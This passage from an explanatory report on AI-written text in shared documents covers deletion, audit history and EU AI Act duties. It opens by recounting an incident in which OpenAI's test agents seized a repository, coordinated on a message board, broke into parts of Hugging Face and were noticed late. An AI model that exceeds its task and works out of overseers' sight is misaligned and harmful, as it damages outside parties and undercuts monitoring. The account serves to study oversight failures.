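- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken control of the repository. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, but the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.
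- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents with the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. More logging alone wouldn't have fixed the decision on 27 June, because staff had already found the board.

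OpenAI now plans to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags worrying behaviour. Unless staff can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident.

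A document team rarely needs to react so quickly. It can let agents change the draft freely but require a person to check a figure before it goes into a budget or an email to a client. The reviewer then checks only the few claims that will be used outside the draft. This works only if the reviewer opens the source, since a rushed approval would have let the 11 percent through under Ana's name.

### Keeping history and deleting it

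Suppose somebody deletes a sentence from the pilot report that blames the fading gain on a named caseworker's sick leave. Earlier revisions still contain the sentence, and the agent's log, a summary in shared memory and the backups may too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have organisations erase their personal data, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. If the caseworker makes a valid request, removing the sentence from the current page won't be enough.

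Erasing it from the old revisions conflicts with the reasons for keeping them. Removing the name changes the hashes, so the history looks as though somebody has tampered with it. It also removes evidence that Ana might need to explain a later edit. Several methods reduce the conflict, but none removes it:

- **Hide the text.** Wikipedia's administrators can hide the text of a revision from the public and leave its entry in the history. This limits who can read the text, but the text still exists.
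- **Replace it with a marker.** The workspace can erase the passage everywhere and record who removed it, when and under which rule. The marker must not repeat what was removed, a mistake that AI assistants often make when they describe their edits.
- **Keep only a hash.** This lets somebody who still has the original prove that it matches. But anyone with a staff list could hash each name until one fits, unless the workspace added a long random value before hashing and later destroyed that value.
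- **Encrypt each passage with its own key.** Destroying the key makes the passage unreadable in every encrypted copy, including backups. The hashes remain valid if they cover the encrypted text. This can't reach a summary that an agent wrote from the readable version.
- **Set time limits.** The workspace could delete full requests and tool outputs after some months and keep the shorter record of who changed what. A 30-day limit at OpenAI would have erased the first messages from May long before the alert on 19 July.

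Deletion, like correction, depends on lineage. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, and include "deletion propagation" among the properties an agent's memory should have. To erase the caseworker's name, Ana needs the same forward list of copies she used to correct the 11 percent.

Confidentiality can also limit what people outside an organisation can verify. METR's private report to OpenAI included over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, and outside readers can't check those paraphrases against the originals.

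### What the EU AI Act requires

An EU regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed several of the Act's deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. These are the main duties that bear on records of AI-written text:

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from | Does it cover an ordinary shared report? |
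|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of events | Providers and users of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | Usually not |
| Human oversight | The same | The same | Usually not |
| Machine-readable marking of AI text | The company that provides the AI system | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market | Yes, if the system generates text, with an exception for standard editing |
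| Telling readers that AI wrote a text | The organisation that publishes it | 2 August 2026 | Only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, and not if a person reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal* gives the dates for high-risk systems, for which the Act requires automatic logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and the organisations using these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, requires something different. An agent that ranks job applicants in a shared spreadsheet would probably fall under these rules. An agent that edits the pilot report probably wouldn't, so Ana's employer could keep no activity log without breaking this part of the Act.

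The marking duty covers ordinary documents more often because it applies to the system that generates the text. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to comply. The Act exempts help with standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. This exemption would cover correcting a comma but not drafting a new section. Changing 18 to 11 is harder to classify because it alters only one number but changes the meaning of the whole sentence. The European Commission has published guidelines on these transparency duties, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions a voluntary code of practice on marking.

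To satisfy the Act, a mark only needs to show that AI generated or altered the text. It does not have to name Ben's agent, identify Ben as its principal or link to the memo, so it would help Ana find text to check but not trace the error.

The duty to tell readers would apply if Ana's employer were a public authority and published the report to inform people about a public service. The authority could omit the notice if a person had reviewed the text and the authority took editorial responsibility for it. To show that the review took place, it would need a record of who checked which version. That record would be more convincing if it also showed that the reviewer had opened the memo.
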